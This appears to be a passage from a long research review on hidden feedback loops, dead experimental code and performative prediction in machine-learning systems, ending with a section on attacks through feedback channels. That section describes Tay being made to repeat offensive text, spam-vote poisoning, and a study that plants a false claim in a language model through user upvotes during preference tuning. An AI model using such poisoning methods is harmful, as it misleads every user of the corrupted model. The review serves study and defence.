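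Chamandy and colleagues simulated such a correction over 52 weeks for a loop with a gain of 0.3. With noise of 0.1, the early predictions were about as bad as uncorrected ones but improved quickly. Noise of 0.7 worked best of the levels they discuss. With noise of 1.3, the predictions started badly and never made up for it. For a weak loop, it makes more sense to run the test for a limited time, then find the team using the scores and fix the loop at its source.

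### Later tests

Operators can also use variation already present in a model's predictions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies how a prediction changes the outcome it predicts, as when a lender charges people it considers risky more interest and so makes them more likely to default. If the lender's model always gives the same prediction for the same applicant details, its records never show what a different prediction would have done. Randomness that the lender has added for another purpose, such as privacy, can provide that evidence. So can a model that sorts people into a few risk bands, because applicants just either side of a boundary are nearly alike but receive different predictions. Both approaches require the lender to have stored its predictions along with the outcomes, and the researchers leave effects that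 spread between people to future work.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) introduces a more drastic test, called CheckerBoard, which temporarily replaces the model's answers with a fixed pattern. Cases in one range of a feature get "yes", cases in the next range get "no", and the answers swap after a set number of cases. If a "yes" attracts more cases of the same kind, the number of such cases rises while their range gets "yes". Longer periods between swaps gave slow loops more time to build up and made the test more likely to detect them.

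With two possible answers, the pattern is wrong about half the time, so it causes many more errors than a small amount of noise. An operator can apply it to only part of the traffic, but this makes the test less sensitive. Gower-Winter and colleagues report false alarms in up to 20 per cent of runs without a loop, although they had set the significance level at 1 per cent. They used synthetic data and three datasets to which they had added feedback themselves.

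None of these later works reports finding an unknown loop in live traffic. A company that found one might not say so, since Google let its researchers disclose little about even a pilot with a planted loop.

All of these tests also need an output that is a number or one of a few categories. There is no obvious way to add 0.1 to a paragraph of text or fit a line to the model's later paragraphs. An operator of a language model could add a phrase to a random half of its answers and later count how often the model produces it unprompted. That might reveal a loop through later training data, but only for that phrase.

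## 2014 to 2015: Google engineers describe both faults as technical debt

While one group at Google was working out how to measure feedback loops, other engineers there were listing reasons machine-learning systems cost so much to maintain. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2014) presented the list in a workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*. The longer version, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, followed in 2015.

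Sculley and colleagues argue that a machine-learning system has all the maintenance problems of ordinary software, plus others of its own. These additional problems arise because parts of the system affect one another through data, so engineers can miss them even if they read every line of code. They accept that a company may have good reasons to take on technical debt by launching quickly and tidying up later, but it can only plan to repay the debt it has noticed.

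### Why dead branches accumulate

A general-purpose machine-learning package rarely fits a company's systems as it comes, so engineers write "glue code" to carry data into and out of it. The 2015 paper suggests that a mature system might be at most 5 per cent machine learning and at least 95 per cent glue. An experimental branch saves the outdoor shop from copying code, much of which is glue.

The extra work comes later, because every change to the shared code has to keep all the branches working. Suppose the shop adds one branch a month, deletes none, and changes the format of its product data once a month. Its engineers have to check 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 branches in the first year and 222 in the second. They can avoid this work by skipping branches they believe are unused, but those branches then accumulate hidden faults, as Power Peg did at Knight.

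Sculley and colleagues also warn of an exponential increase in cyclomatic complexity. Programmers usually define that measure as the number of decision points plus one, so ten independent branches give a simple program a complexity of only 11. The number of branch combinations does grow exponentially, which makes full testing impractical.

The engineers advise teams to re-examine each experimental branch periodically and remove what nobody uses. They write that a system often uses only a few of its possible branches, and that many others may be experiments someone ran once and abandoned. They don't say how often to look, or how to tell whether a branch is still in use. They also want teams to reward people for deleting features as much as for improving accuracy, which would give the shop's developer a reason to do the clean-up that otherwise keeps being postponed.

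The workshop version included an example from Google. *Machine Learning* (2016), a blog post summarising that version, quotes the passage. While cleaning up one important machine-learning system, engineers found they could remove tens of thousands of lines of unused experimental code. A rewrite then made it much easier and less risky to try new algorithms. The 2015 version leaves this example out and cites Knight Capital instead.

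### Two systems that never exchange data

Sculley and colleagues worry more about hidden feedback loops than direct ones, which take a lot of work to analyse but are at least a familiar kind of statistical problem. In one of their examples, one system chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews shown beside them. Neither uses the other's output as input, but both learn from the same visitors.

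Suppose the outdoor shop has two such systems, and its recommender gets better at finding jackets that people want. Visitors now buy without reading the reviews. The review system gets fewer clicks, and after retraining it favours more dramatic reviews, which attract attention. Those reviews change which jackets people click on, and the recommender learns from those clicks. To each team, customers seem to have changed their habits.

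In the simplest case, the gain of such a loop is the product of the two systems' responses to each other. If a change of 1 in the recommender's output moves the review system's output by 0.6, and a change of 1 in the reviews moves the recommender by 0.5, the gain is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and disturbances fade quickly. If both teams then make their models twice as responsive, the gain rises to 1.2 × 1.0 = 1.2, and disturbances grow. A team that tests its own model while the other system stays fixed would not predict this.

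The paper's other example involves two investment companies, each with a model that predicts share prices. A bug makes one model buy too much of a share, the price rises, and the second company's model reacts to the rise. Its trades move the price again, and the first model takes the new price as input. No engineer at either company can inspect both programs, so even a perfect map of one company's systems would not show the whole loop.

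### Undeclared consumers

Many hidden loops could start with an undeclared consumer like the shop's newsletter. The workshop version describes a model that predicts how often readers will click each news headline. Another module sets the size of the headlines, and its engineers start using the predicted click rate as an input. Larger headlines attract more clicks, so the predictions rise, and the module enlarges the headlines again. The system could keep gradually increasing the size of every headline.

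Sculley and colleagues say such consumers appear because engineers with a deadline use the most convenient signal, and a model's predictions are often in a log that anyone can read. They recommend access restrictions or strict agreements about the service each team provides to others. Either measure could have exposed the headline loop before it began, but would not affect the reviews or the trading models, where no system reads another's output.

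Undeclared consumers cause problems even without a loop. Suppose the shop's newsletter includes every product with a score above zero. If the engineers shift the scale so that a typical product scores 0.5 instead of 0, the front page looks the same because the order hasn't changed, but the newsletter now includes most of the catalogue. Undeclared consumers also make dead code harder to recognise. A program that no longer supplies the front page may look unused to its owners while another team still depends on its log.

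### An input that only looks dead

Knight's failure came from keeping old code, but the 2015 paper also gives an example in which deletion causes the harm. A company replaces its product numbers and, to ease the change, gives its model both the old and the new numbers as inputs. New products have only a new number, but older products may have both. Staff come to see the old numbers as obsolete, but the model keeps using them because its training doesn't favor the new ones.

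Suppose the model gives an older jacket a score of 2, half from each number. A year later, an engineer cleaning up the code deletes the part that fills in the old numbers. The jacket's score falls to 1, and the scores of other older products also drop, while new products keep theirs. The workshop version, as *Machine Learning* summarises it, adds that the company's regression tests, which check that existing functions still work, don't catch the change because no other program uses the old numbers.

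Ordinary programming tools can list every part of a program that calls a function, so an engineer can check before deleting it. Few tools could do the same for data. Google had built one, and according to the workshop version, it let one team safely delete thousands of lines of code for model inputs every quarter. Sculley and colleagues also recommend regularly testing a model with each input removed in turn.

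### Experience without a rate

The 2015 paper gives no figure for how often either fault occurs. It draws on experience with live systems and acknowledges that technical debt has no strict metric to track over time. Its main example is the Knight Capital loss, which it puts at $465 million and links to "obsolete experimental codepaths". The regulator's order doesn't support that description of the code.

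When the authors replaced the Google clean-up with Knight, they dropped their only first-hand example of dead code with a stated size. Even that example was weak evidence, because it included no accident caused by the code and no figure for the whole system, so the tens of thousands of lines could have been most of the program or a small part of it.

The evidence for hidden loops is weaker still. The examples of headlines, reviews and trading models are all hypothetical. They show convincingly how a loop could form, but the paper doesn't identify any real system in which one did.

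Breck, Cai and colleagues, a Google team that included Sculley, later drew on similar experience to write 28 tests and monitoring requirements for machine-learning systems in production. These can help a team judge how much technical debt its system carries, but they don't measure how common dead code paths or hidden feedback loops are across systems.

### Counting what developers admit

Other researchers have looked for technical debt in open-source projects. Most count self-admitted technical debt, meaning comments, often beginning with "TODO" or "HACK", in which a developer admits that the code needs more work.

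In *An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software* (2023), Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues set out to check whether the debts on Google's list are common in practice. They compared 318 machine-learning projects with 318 others and found that the median share of admitted debt was twice as high in the machine-learning projects. They had named dead experimental code paths as one reason to expect more debt there, but the higher share doesn't show that dead code is responsible. They studied only code comments and left debt in data and models to later work.

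For *23 Shades of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (2022), OBrien, Biswas and colleagues collected 68,820 comments from 2,641 machine-learning projects and classified 856 by hand. One of their 23 machine-learning types, "Unnecessary Model Code", covers model code that is unreachable, outdated or no longer needed, as well as code that slows the program down. One developer wrote, "I don't think this is needed anymore". This type and four others, including glue code and reliance on outside libraries, together received 127 of the 556 machine-learning labels, so unneeded code accounts for less than 23 per cent of them, and possibly far less. None of the 23 types covers feedback loops, although the researchers took several types directly from the 2015 paper.

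Projects built on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have different kinds of technical debt. In *PromptDebt*, Aljohani and Do (2025) started from 93,142 Python files, collected in January 2024, that use such models or related tools. They found 6,042 comments in which developers admitted technical debt, and classified 998 of them by hand. Of those 998, 181 concerned the use of language models. The largest group, with 66 comments, concerned prompts, the written instructions that a program sends to a model. The other four types concerned model settings, supporting frameworks, running costs and further training. None of the five types covered dead code or feedback loops.

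Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, compared 159 language-model projects with 159 older machine-learning projects and 159 projects without machine learning. Their software classed 3.95 per cent of comments in the language-model projects as self-admitted technical debt, compared with 4.10 per cent in the older machine-learning projects and 3.23 per cent in the projects without machine learning. The rate in older machine-learning projects was thus only 1.27 times the rate in projects without machine learning, whereas Bhatia and colleagues had found it to be twice as high.

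These percentages are probably too high. The researchers read 377 of the comments detected in language-model projects and found that 166 (44 per cent) did not admit debt. If the same proportion holds for the rest, the true share in those projects is about 2.2 per cent. The software may also have made more mistakes in some kinds of project than in others, which could change the ranking.

Selvanayagam and colleagues group requests to remove dead code with requests to simplify or restructure code, so they give no separate percentage for dead code. Another of their categories may better indicate where dead code will come from. About 11 per cent of the 143 comments they could classify concern temporary code that is needed only until someone else's software changes. One example, "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated", refers to an outside library. After the update, the temporary code has no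 purpose, but it stays in the program until someone remembers to remove it.

All these counts include only problems that a developer knew about. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) argues that developers can't admit debt they can't see in their work, so most debt in prompts never appears in a comment. This objection is even stronger for forgotten experimental branches and unmapped feedback loops.

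### What automatic checks can find

Automatic checkers search for "code smells", patterns that often indicate a deeper problem, rather than relying on developers' admissions. *The Prevalence of Code Smells in Machine Learning projects* (2021) reports that Pylint, a checker for Python code, issued 26,307 warnings across 74 projects about unused items loaded in bulk from other files, 986 about unused variables and 902 about unused function arguments. One line of code can load hundreds of items, which probably explains much of the first figure. *Comparing ML-Specific and General Python Code Smells Across Project Characteristics* (2026) excludes warnings about loaded files and lists unused variables and arguments among the 20 most frequent remaining Pylint warnings.

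Most of these leftovers are harmless, but Pylint would miss the more dangerous kind. The shop's program still contains a line that calls `rank_by_region`, so a checker treats the function as used. Only the flag's setting, which the shop may store somewhere else, shows that the function never runs.

*Code Smells in Machine Learning Systems* (2022) examines a selection of past code changes. Of these, 17 per cent dealt with leftover debugging code, which developers add temporarily while looking for an error, and 2 per cent dealt with outside packages that the program didn't need. Both figures are shares of the problems that developers noticed and fixed, so they don't measure how many remain in the code.

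None of these studies counts hidden feedback loops, and no published count seems to exist. An open-source project could hardly supply one, because its public files usually leave out users' clicks and any programs from other teams that a loop might run through. The files seldom include live flag settings either, so they can't show which branches are dead. DoorDash's count of stale flags covers only one company and depends mainly on how long engineers had left a flag alone. To estimate how common hidden loops are, companies would have to run something like the noise test on many live models and publish all the results, including those from models where they found no loop.

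## 2016 to 2026: when a feedback loop settles and when it runs away

Since 2016, researchers have studied in detail how feedback loops degrade a system without an attacker. They mainly ask whether a loop's effects die out, settle at a wrong value or keep growing. Most of the answers come from mathematics and simulation.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. If officers record more crime wherever they patrol, the forecasts affect the records used to make later forecasts. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) examined this risk in Oakland, California, using an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest US vendors. The algorithm divides a city into grid squares and uses past crime records to forecast each square's crime for the next day.

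Lum and Isaac estimated drug use without police data by combining a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matched Oakland's demographics. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two areas with largely non-white and low-income residents as in the areas outside them. When the researchers ran the algorithm for every day of 2011, it targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

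That run contained no loop, because the police records it used did not depend on the forecasts. It showed only that the algorithm reproduced a skew already in the data. Lum and Isaac then added a loop. They assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime in each targeted square, and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The predicted gap between targeted squares and the rest widened compared with the first run.

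The 20 per cent figure was assumed, not measured. Critics also questioned the drug-use estimates and pointed out that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that she and Isaac chose drug crime because independent data existed for it. She adds that the loop does not depend on the drug-use estimates, since the extra crimes discovered in targeted squares would distort even records that were representative at first.

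### Patrols as draws from an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop using an urn of coloured balls. Red balls represent past crime records from area A, and black balls represent those from area B. Every day the police draw a ball at random, patrol the area it represents and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

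Suppose the areas have equal crime rates and one record each, and officers find a crime on every visit. The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2. If it is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the second draw is 2/3. After another red, it is 3/4. The chance of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice what it would be with fair coin tosses.

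After three days the urn holds five balls, and it is equally likely to contain one, two, three or four red ones. Area A's share of patrols eventually settles at a level set by chance. With this starting urn, every share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one of the two areas ends up with over 90 per cent of the patrols, even though the areas are identical. With hundreds of records at the start, chance matters much less, but the patrols stay close to whatever split those records showed.

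If the crime rates differ even slightly, all patrols in the urn model eventually go to the area with the higher rate. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens when officers find crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send only 52 per cent of them to B.

"Eventually" can be a very long time, however. Ignoring random variation, B's records grow as the 1.1th power of A's. If both areas start with ten records, A's must grow 2¹⁰ = 1,024-fold before B has twice as many. That takes about 290,000 visits, or nearly 800 years at one a day. The process is much faster if the software discards old records. In their simulations, Ensign and colleagues let each ball disappear with a probability of 1 per cent per round. At that rate, B's records would reach twice A's in about two years. Engineers often train on recent data to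 keep a model up to date, which can turn a negligible loop into a serious one.

For Oakland, the researchers started the urn with 609 records from the area with the most recorded crime and 379 from the area with the second most. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, it came to receive all of them.

Crimes reported by the public weaken the loop because they can enter the records without a patrol. When Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the simulation still settled at the wrong share. But with the Oakland figures, their formula gives the first area a share of 60 per cent, which is an error of about 3 percentage points rather than a complete runaway. This assumes that people report crime at its true rate everywhere, whether or not they see police nearby, and the researchers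 consider that assumption generous.

### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction. After officers find a crime, the software draws a second ball and adds the record only if its colour differs from the first. Suppose 90 per cent of the balls are red, for area A, and the rest are black, for area B. Police visit A on 90 per cent of days, but the second ball is black only 10 per cent of the time, so the chance of adding a record from A is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 times its crime rate. For B, it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 times its crime rate. Because the multiplier is the same for both areas, new records arrive in proportion to crime.

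If crime rates were equal, this method would discard 82 per cent of the discovered crimes. A department could instead keep every record and weight it by the inverse of the chance of a patrol, so that a crime found in B would count nine times as much as one found in A. Neither method works if patrols stop visiting an area, because there are then no records from that area to correct.

The researchers also tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated one-year runs. The patrol shares varied widely from run to run without the correction, but fluctuated around the right value with it. The correction adjusts only for how often officers visit each area, so it may not work in a real city if they notice some crimes more readily in one area than in another.

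### A field trial in Los Angeles

The best field evidence comes from a trial of PredPol's method in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 target boxes made by either the algorithm or a crime analyst, with the source chosen at random. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler found no significant difference in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested on the algorithm's days and the analyst's days. Arrests inside the boxes were roughly twice as high on the algorithm's days, but its boxes also had more crime. Compared with the analyst's days, arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

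The trial is reassuring about immediate bias, but it could not show whether a loop would build over years. The maps alternated within each division, so crimes recorded on the algorithm's days probably entered the data behind both kinds of map. The trial also targeted burglary and car crime, which victims usually report themselves, so patrols influence those records less than they influence drug arrests. Patrols may also create a damping loop by deterring crime. In the trial, the algorithm's patrols were associated with an average fall in crime of 7.4 per cent, though with large uncertainty.

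*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a 2021 investigation that found PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. But skewed records could produce that pattern without a feedback loop, as they did in the first Oakland run.

More recent work still relies on simulation. *FairSense* (2025) includes a policing example in which all the crimes are synthetic. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) uses real crime data from Baltimore to compare three systems. In most scenarios, racial inequality in the simulated policing grew over time, unless a change in the crime data moved police attention to other neighbourhoods. A feedback loop in a changing city may therefore not show the steady growth that the urn model predicts.

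### When repeated retraining settles

The urn is a model of one particular system. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) look for a general condition under which retraining settles. They call a prediction performative if acting on it can change the outcome, as when a bank charges high interest to a borrower it expects to default, which makes default more likely.

Suppose the bank forecasts that 70 per cent of a group will repay. Higher forecasts lead to cheaper loans, which are easier to repay, so 74 per cent repay. The bank retrains its model and forecasts 74 per cent, and repayment rises to 74.8 per cent. After the next retraining it reaches 74.96 per cent, and the series approaches 75 per cent, where forecast and outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability, because retraining on the data the model has produced gives the same model.

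Their condition for reaching such a point combines three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the model's error function can change as the parameters or the data change.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the error function. A high γ means that the error rises steeply as the parameters move away from their best values.

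If the model is some distance from its stable point, its data differ from the stable data by at most ε times that distance. This changes the slope of the error function by at most εβ times the distance. Because the curvature is at least γ, the best parameters move by at most εβ/γ times the distance. Each retraining therefore multiplies the model's distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

| εβ/γ | Maximum distance after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
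|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.73 | 6.19 |

The table starts with the model at a distance of 1 from its stable point. At a ratio of 0.5, the model must approach that point. At 1.2, the maximum possible distance grows, but the actual distance may still shrink. Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which retraining fails at a ratio of 1 or more, but they don't prove that it always fails.

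Their simulation shows that the condition is stricter than necessary. They used 18,357 records from a public credit data set and let simulated applicants adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Only the sensitivity setting of 0.01 met the condition, but they report that retraining converged within a few rounds for "small values" of sensitivity and diverged only when the sensitivity was too large.

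The table also assumes unlimited data in every round. With a finite sample, the guarantee requires a ratio below 0.5, which even the first row just misses. The number of records required also grows very quickly with the number of features. With ten features and one outcome, halving the permitted distance from the stable point multiplies that number by roughly 2¹¹ = 2,048. Few operators could use this guarantee to certify a live system, but it shows which changes would help. A stronger penalty on large parameter values, for example, raises γ, which lowers the ratio but also makes the model respond less to real changes.

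A loop that fails to settle can oscillate instead of growing in one direction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation app that recommends a side road to everyone leaving a concert, causing a traffic jam there. If the app then sends everyone back to the main road, the jam moves with them. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical version in which the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever, although a constant prediction of 0.5 would have the lowest error.

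### A stable model may not be the most accurate

In the bank example, the stable forecast of 75 per cent is correct, but it does not have the lowest error. If the bank forecast 83 per cent instead, about 77 per cent would repay. That forecast would be 6 points too high, but the average squared error for individual customers would fall from 0.188 to 0.183. This is because the higher forecast makes more people repay, and outcomes are easier to predict when more of them are the same.

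This case is harmless because the customers benefit. But exaggerating the risk of default could reduce the error in the same way, by causing more customers to default. An operator who compares models only by their error after launch may therefore choose the one that most influences what happens to customers.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the data depend only on the current model, but people take time to respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may adjust to an app within hours, while loan applicants may take years to learn what a lender rewards. A lender that retrains every month may never see applicants' settled response to any one model. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no data set that records how people responded to a series of models in live use. Experiments in this field instead add an invented response to real data or use entirely artificial data.

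### Errors that vanish or grow without limit

Veprikov and colleagues study a model's errors instead of its parameters. Their main theorem covers two extremes, one where the errors shrink, as described earlier, and one where they spread without limit.

They tested this on two artificial data sets, each with 2,000 items and ten features, using simple linear models. At each step, the simulation either kept an item's true outcome or replaced it with a random value near the model's prediction. One setting controlled the share of outcomes replaced, and another controlled how widely the replacements scattered around the predictions, as a multiple of the model's current error.

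| Share of outcomes replaced | Scatter | What happened to the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | Shrank towards zero |
| 10% | 0.9 | Stayed about the same |
| 100% | 3 | Spread without limit |

The middle case fell between the extremes because, when 10 per cent of outcomes carry 0.9 times the current error variance and the other 90 per cent carry the original variance, the total settles at 0.9/(1 − 0.09), or about 99 per cent of its original value. With every outcome replaced and a scatter of 3, the variance triples each round because no true outcomes are left to limit it. The behaviour of a house-price model therefore depends heavily on how many sellers and buyers still agree on prices without looking at the estimate.

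These results rest on proofs and artificial data alone, and each simulation holds the users' reliance on the model constant.

### Why keeping old data helps

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that using data from earlier rounds can make retraining settle in more cases, and faster. Many operators discard this older data because it no longer describes current customers.

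Training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest can stabilize a feedback loop, and the effect is easiest to see in a loop that swings back and forth. Suppose each retraining puts the model on the opposite side of its stable point, 1.2 times as far away. Starting from 1, the distance goes to −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73. If the operator instead trains on equal amounts of data from the last two rounds, the distances after −1.2 are 0.12, 0.65, −0.46 and −0.11. The swings die out because the high and low rounds partly cancel.

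Averaging the last two rounds doesn't stop a loop that always pushes the same way. With a gain of +1.2, it only slows the growth, to about 13 per cent per round. Data from before the model's launch are more useful because the model did not influence them. If they make up 20 per cent of every training set, the gain falls to 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 and the loop settles, although a persistent push still ends up 25 times its original size. At 50 per cent, the gain is 0.6 and the push ends up only 2.5 times its original size. But the old data also limit the model's response to real changes in what customers want.

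The same reasoning applies to a model trained on text or images that an earlier model produced. Repeating this over several models can gradually reduce quality and variety, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose the outdoor shop uses a text model to write product descriptions, and one description in 100 mentions gaiters. The shop trains the next model on 100 of these descriptions. The chance that none of them mentions gaiters is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37 per cent. In that case, if each new model only reproduces the frequencies in its training data, neither the next model nor any of its successors will mention gaiters.

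Common features become more uniform too. In a much simpler example, each model learns only the average and variance of 100 numbers, then generates 100 new ones for its successor. The variance shrinks by 1 per cent per generation on average, because a sample varies slightly less around its own average than around the true one. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 37 per cent of the original.

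Keeping the original data prevents both kinds of loss. If every training set includes the first 100 descriptions, gaiters can't disappear from it. In the example with numbers, using 10 per cent original data in each generation keeps the variance at about 91 per cent of its starting value. A real language model does much more than copy frequencies, and can combine words it has learned separately. These examples therefore show how collapse can happen, but not how fast it would happen in practice.

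### A recommender that only seems to improve

A recommender can lose variety while its accuracy appears to rise. Suppose the shop sells two equally popular jackets and shows them equally often. A model that predicts which one the next visitor will click is right half the time. A feedback loop then gives the first jacket 90 per cent of the views. Since visitors still like both equally, the first jacket gets 90 per cent of the clicks, and a model that always predicts it is right 90 per cent of the time.

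The model's predictions have become easier because the shop now offers less choice, but the model has learned nothing new about customers. Accuracy did rise from 50 to 90 per cent, so the shop might reasonably trust the recommender with more of the site.

The shop can check by counting how many different products receive most of the views. If accuracy rises while that number falls, the model's own influence on visitors may be making its predictions more accurate. The same pattern could also appear because the model has correctly learned that most visitors want the same few products, so the shop needs other evidence to tell the two apart.

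### What an operator could measure

The most direct check is to compare the model's error on data it has influenced with its error on data it hasn't. The shop could fill the front page at random for a small share of visitors. In the example of the two jackets, the model would be right 90 per cent of the time on ordinary pages and 50 per cent of the time on random ones. About 2,000 clicks on random pages would be enough to estimate the accuracy there to within roughly 2 percentage points. The shop should keep the same visitors in the random group for months and leave them out of the recommender's newsletter, because a customer who sees one jacket every week may come to prefer it.

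Google Flu Trends estimated flu cases from people's searches, and it overestimated them from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac report that many people blame changes to another Google system, which had begun suggesting flu-related searches to people who weren't ill. This would be a full feedback loop only if the flu estimates also influenced the suggestions. Either way, detecting the error required data independent of the searches, such as a separate count of flu cases.

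Shrinking variance is easier to monitor because it requires only the errors that the operator already records. In the simulations by Veprikov and colleagues, the errors also stopped following the bell-shaped normal distribution as predictions replaced true outcomes. Real errors are often not normally distributed, so an operator should look for a change in the shape of their distribution. A better model can also reduce the variance, but then the errors should shrink on the random pages too.

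Retraining dates provide another clue. A wet spring can change what customers buy, but there's no reason for its effects to begin just after the shop updates its model. If purchases repeatedly shift after an update, the model is probably influencing them. But because the shop always retrains on Sunday night, it could mistake an ordinary difference between weekends and weekdays for an effect of the model. To avoid this, it could toss a coin each Sunday to decide whether to retrain, then compare the weeks that follow an update with those that don't.

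Retraining dates help less with a slow loop. The Baltimore researchers had a related problem even in simulation, and chose not to extend their runs because over a longer period they could not have separated the effect of feedback from changes in crime itself. The shop could handle this better by keeping some visitors on an old version of the model for several months. If those visitors' purchases change as much as everyone else's, the cause is probably outside the model.

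## 2016 to 2026: attacks through the feedback a system learns from

A feedback loop feeds outside data into a model, so anyone who can influence that data can influence the model. Comparing visitors served by old and new versions of the model would not show whether someone is doing this on purpose.

Operators can filter only the channels they know about. The outdoor shop might discard front-page clicks from any visitor who clicks hundreds of times an hour. But a jacket maker could sign up for the newsletter under several hundred email addresses and click on his own jackets every Thursday. The engineers wouldn't check for those clicks because they don't know about the newsletter loop.

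### How much Tay learned

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within hours it was posting racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it the next day. People often cite Tay as a system that users taught to be racist. Microsoft's first statement supported that reading by attributing the inappropriate replies to learning (Ingram, 2016, *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*). A spokesperson then blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" (eWeek, *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). The company's head of research apologised on 25 March (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

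At least some of the posts involved no learning. If a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay repeated whatever came next, which Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, calls a poorly conceived piece of programming. Users then spread screenshots of the results. Showing that Tay had learned a phrase would require finding it in a later reply to someone who had not asked for it. Exploring Possibility Space (2016) first said that abuse had trained Tay, but withdrew the claim the same day after a search found no such reply.

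The blogger also cited a Business Insider article reporting that only some of the offensive posts were repetitions, and eWeek wrote that Tay went on to generate its own. Even posts that weren't repetitions don't prove that Tay learned from its attackers, because a chatbot can produce offensive text from its original training data. It can also imitate posts in its current input, as xAI's chatbot Grok did in 2025.

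Users could therefore influence Tay through public conversation, and a single message was enough to make it repeat something. Nobody outside Microsoft can say how much conversation it took to change Tay's later replies, or whether any did. The public noticed the problem at once because Tay posted in public. On 30 March Microsoft accidentally released Tay again during a test, and it posted about drugs before the company shut it down a second time (Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*). The second release doesn't settle whether the previous week's abuse had a lasting effect on Tay.

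### False votes on spam

Attacks on spam filters are older and much better documented. An email provider lets users mark a message as "not spam" and uses those votes to improve its filter. A spammer who controls enough accounts can send his mail to them and mark it as "not spam".

Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that Microsoft sued a bulk emailer in 2010 over votes of this kind from phony accounts on its Hotmail service. An associate of the emailer had claimed that the messages weren't spam and that many users had moved them out of the junk folder themselves. A provider that sees only the votes can't easily disprove that claim.

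Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, analysed four months of votes at a large web mail provider. Existing methods could not detect the false votes, so the researchers used clustering, which groups accounts that behave alike, and identified 1.1 million accounts that spammers might have taken over. The false votes let spammers keep sending from the same internet addresses for longer, though probably only until the provider found other evidence against those addresses.

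The attacks continued at Google, where spammers tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Elie Bursztein, who worked on the company's defences against abuse, describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 (Bursztein 2018, *Attacks against machine learning*). He doesn't say what share of all reports these made up, how Google detected them or whether it changed the filter.

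In a 2008 laboratory experiment, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues controlled 1 per cent of the messages used to train SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from labelled mail, and made the filter useless. The attacker sends messages that recipients correctly label as spam, but their wording trains the filter to block legitimate mail too. Because the labels are correct, checking whether the people labelling mail are honest would not stop the attack.

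### Votes that change a language model's answers

Companies that run chatbots also collect votes, usually as a thumbs up or thumbs down beside each answer. In preference tuning, they train the model to give more answers like those that people liked. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether one user could exploit this to change what the model tells everyone. (A faulty reward can also push a model in the wrong direction by accident, with no attacker involved.)

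The attacker in this experiment can only ask questions and vote on the model's answers, so a false claim has to appear in an answer before the attacker can upvote it. If the claim appears in a fraction *p* of answers, the attacker can collect upvotes at a rate proportional to *p*. In a simplified model with two possible answers, the effect of each upvote is proportional to 1 − *p*, because a claim that already appears every time can't become more likely. The combined effect is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 when *p* is 5 per cent and 0.25 when *p* is 50 per cent. The experiment therefore used questions that made the model give a true statement and a false one about equally often.

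The researchers simulated the votes and mixed them with ordinary feedback from a public data set. Most tests used an open model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. One false claim was that an invented animal, the "wag", exists. Afterwards the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions without the attacker's special wording.

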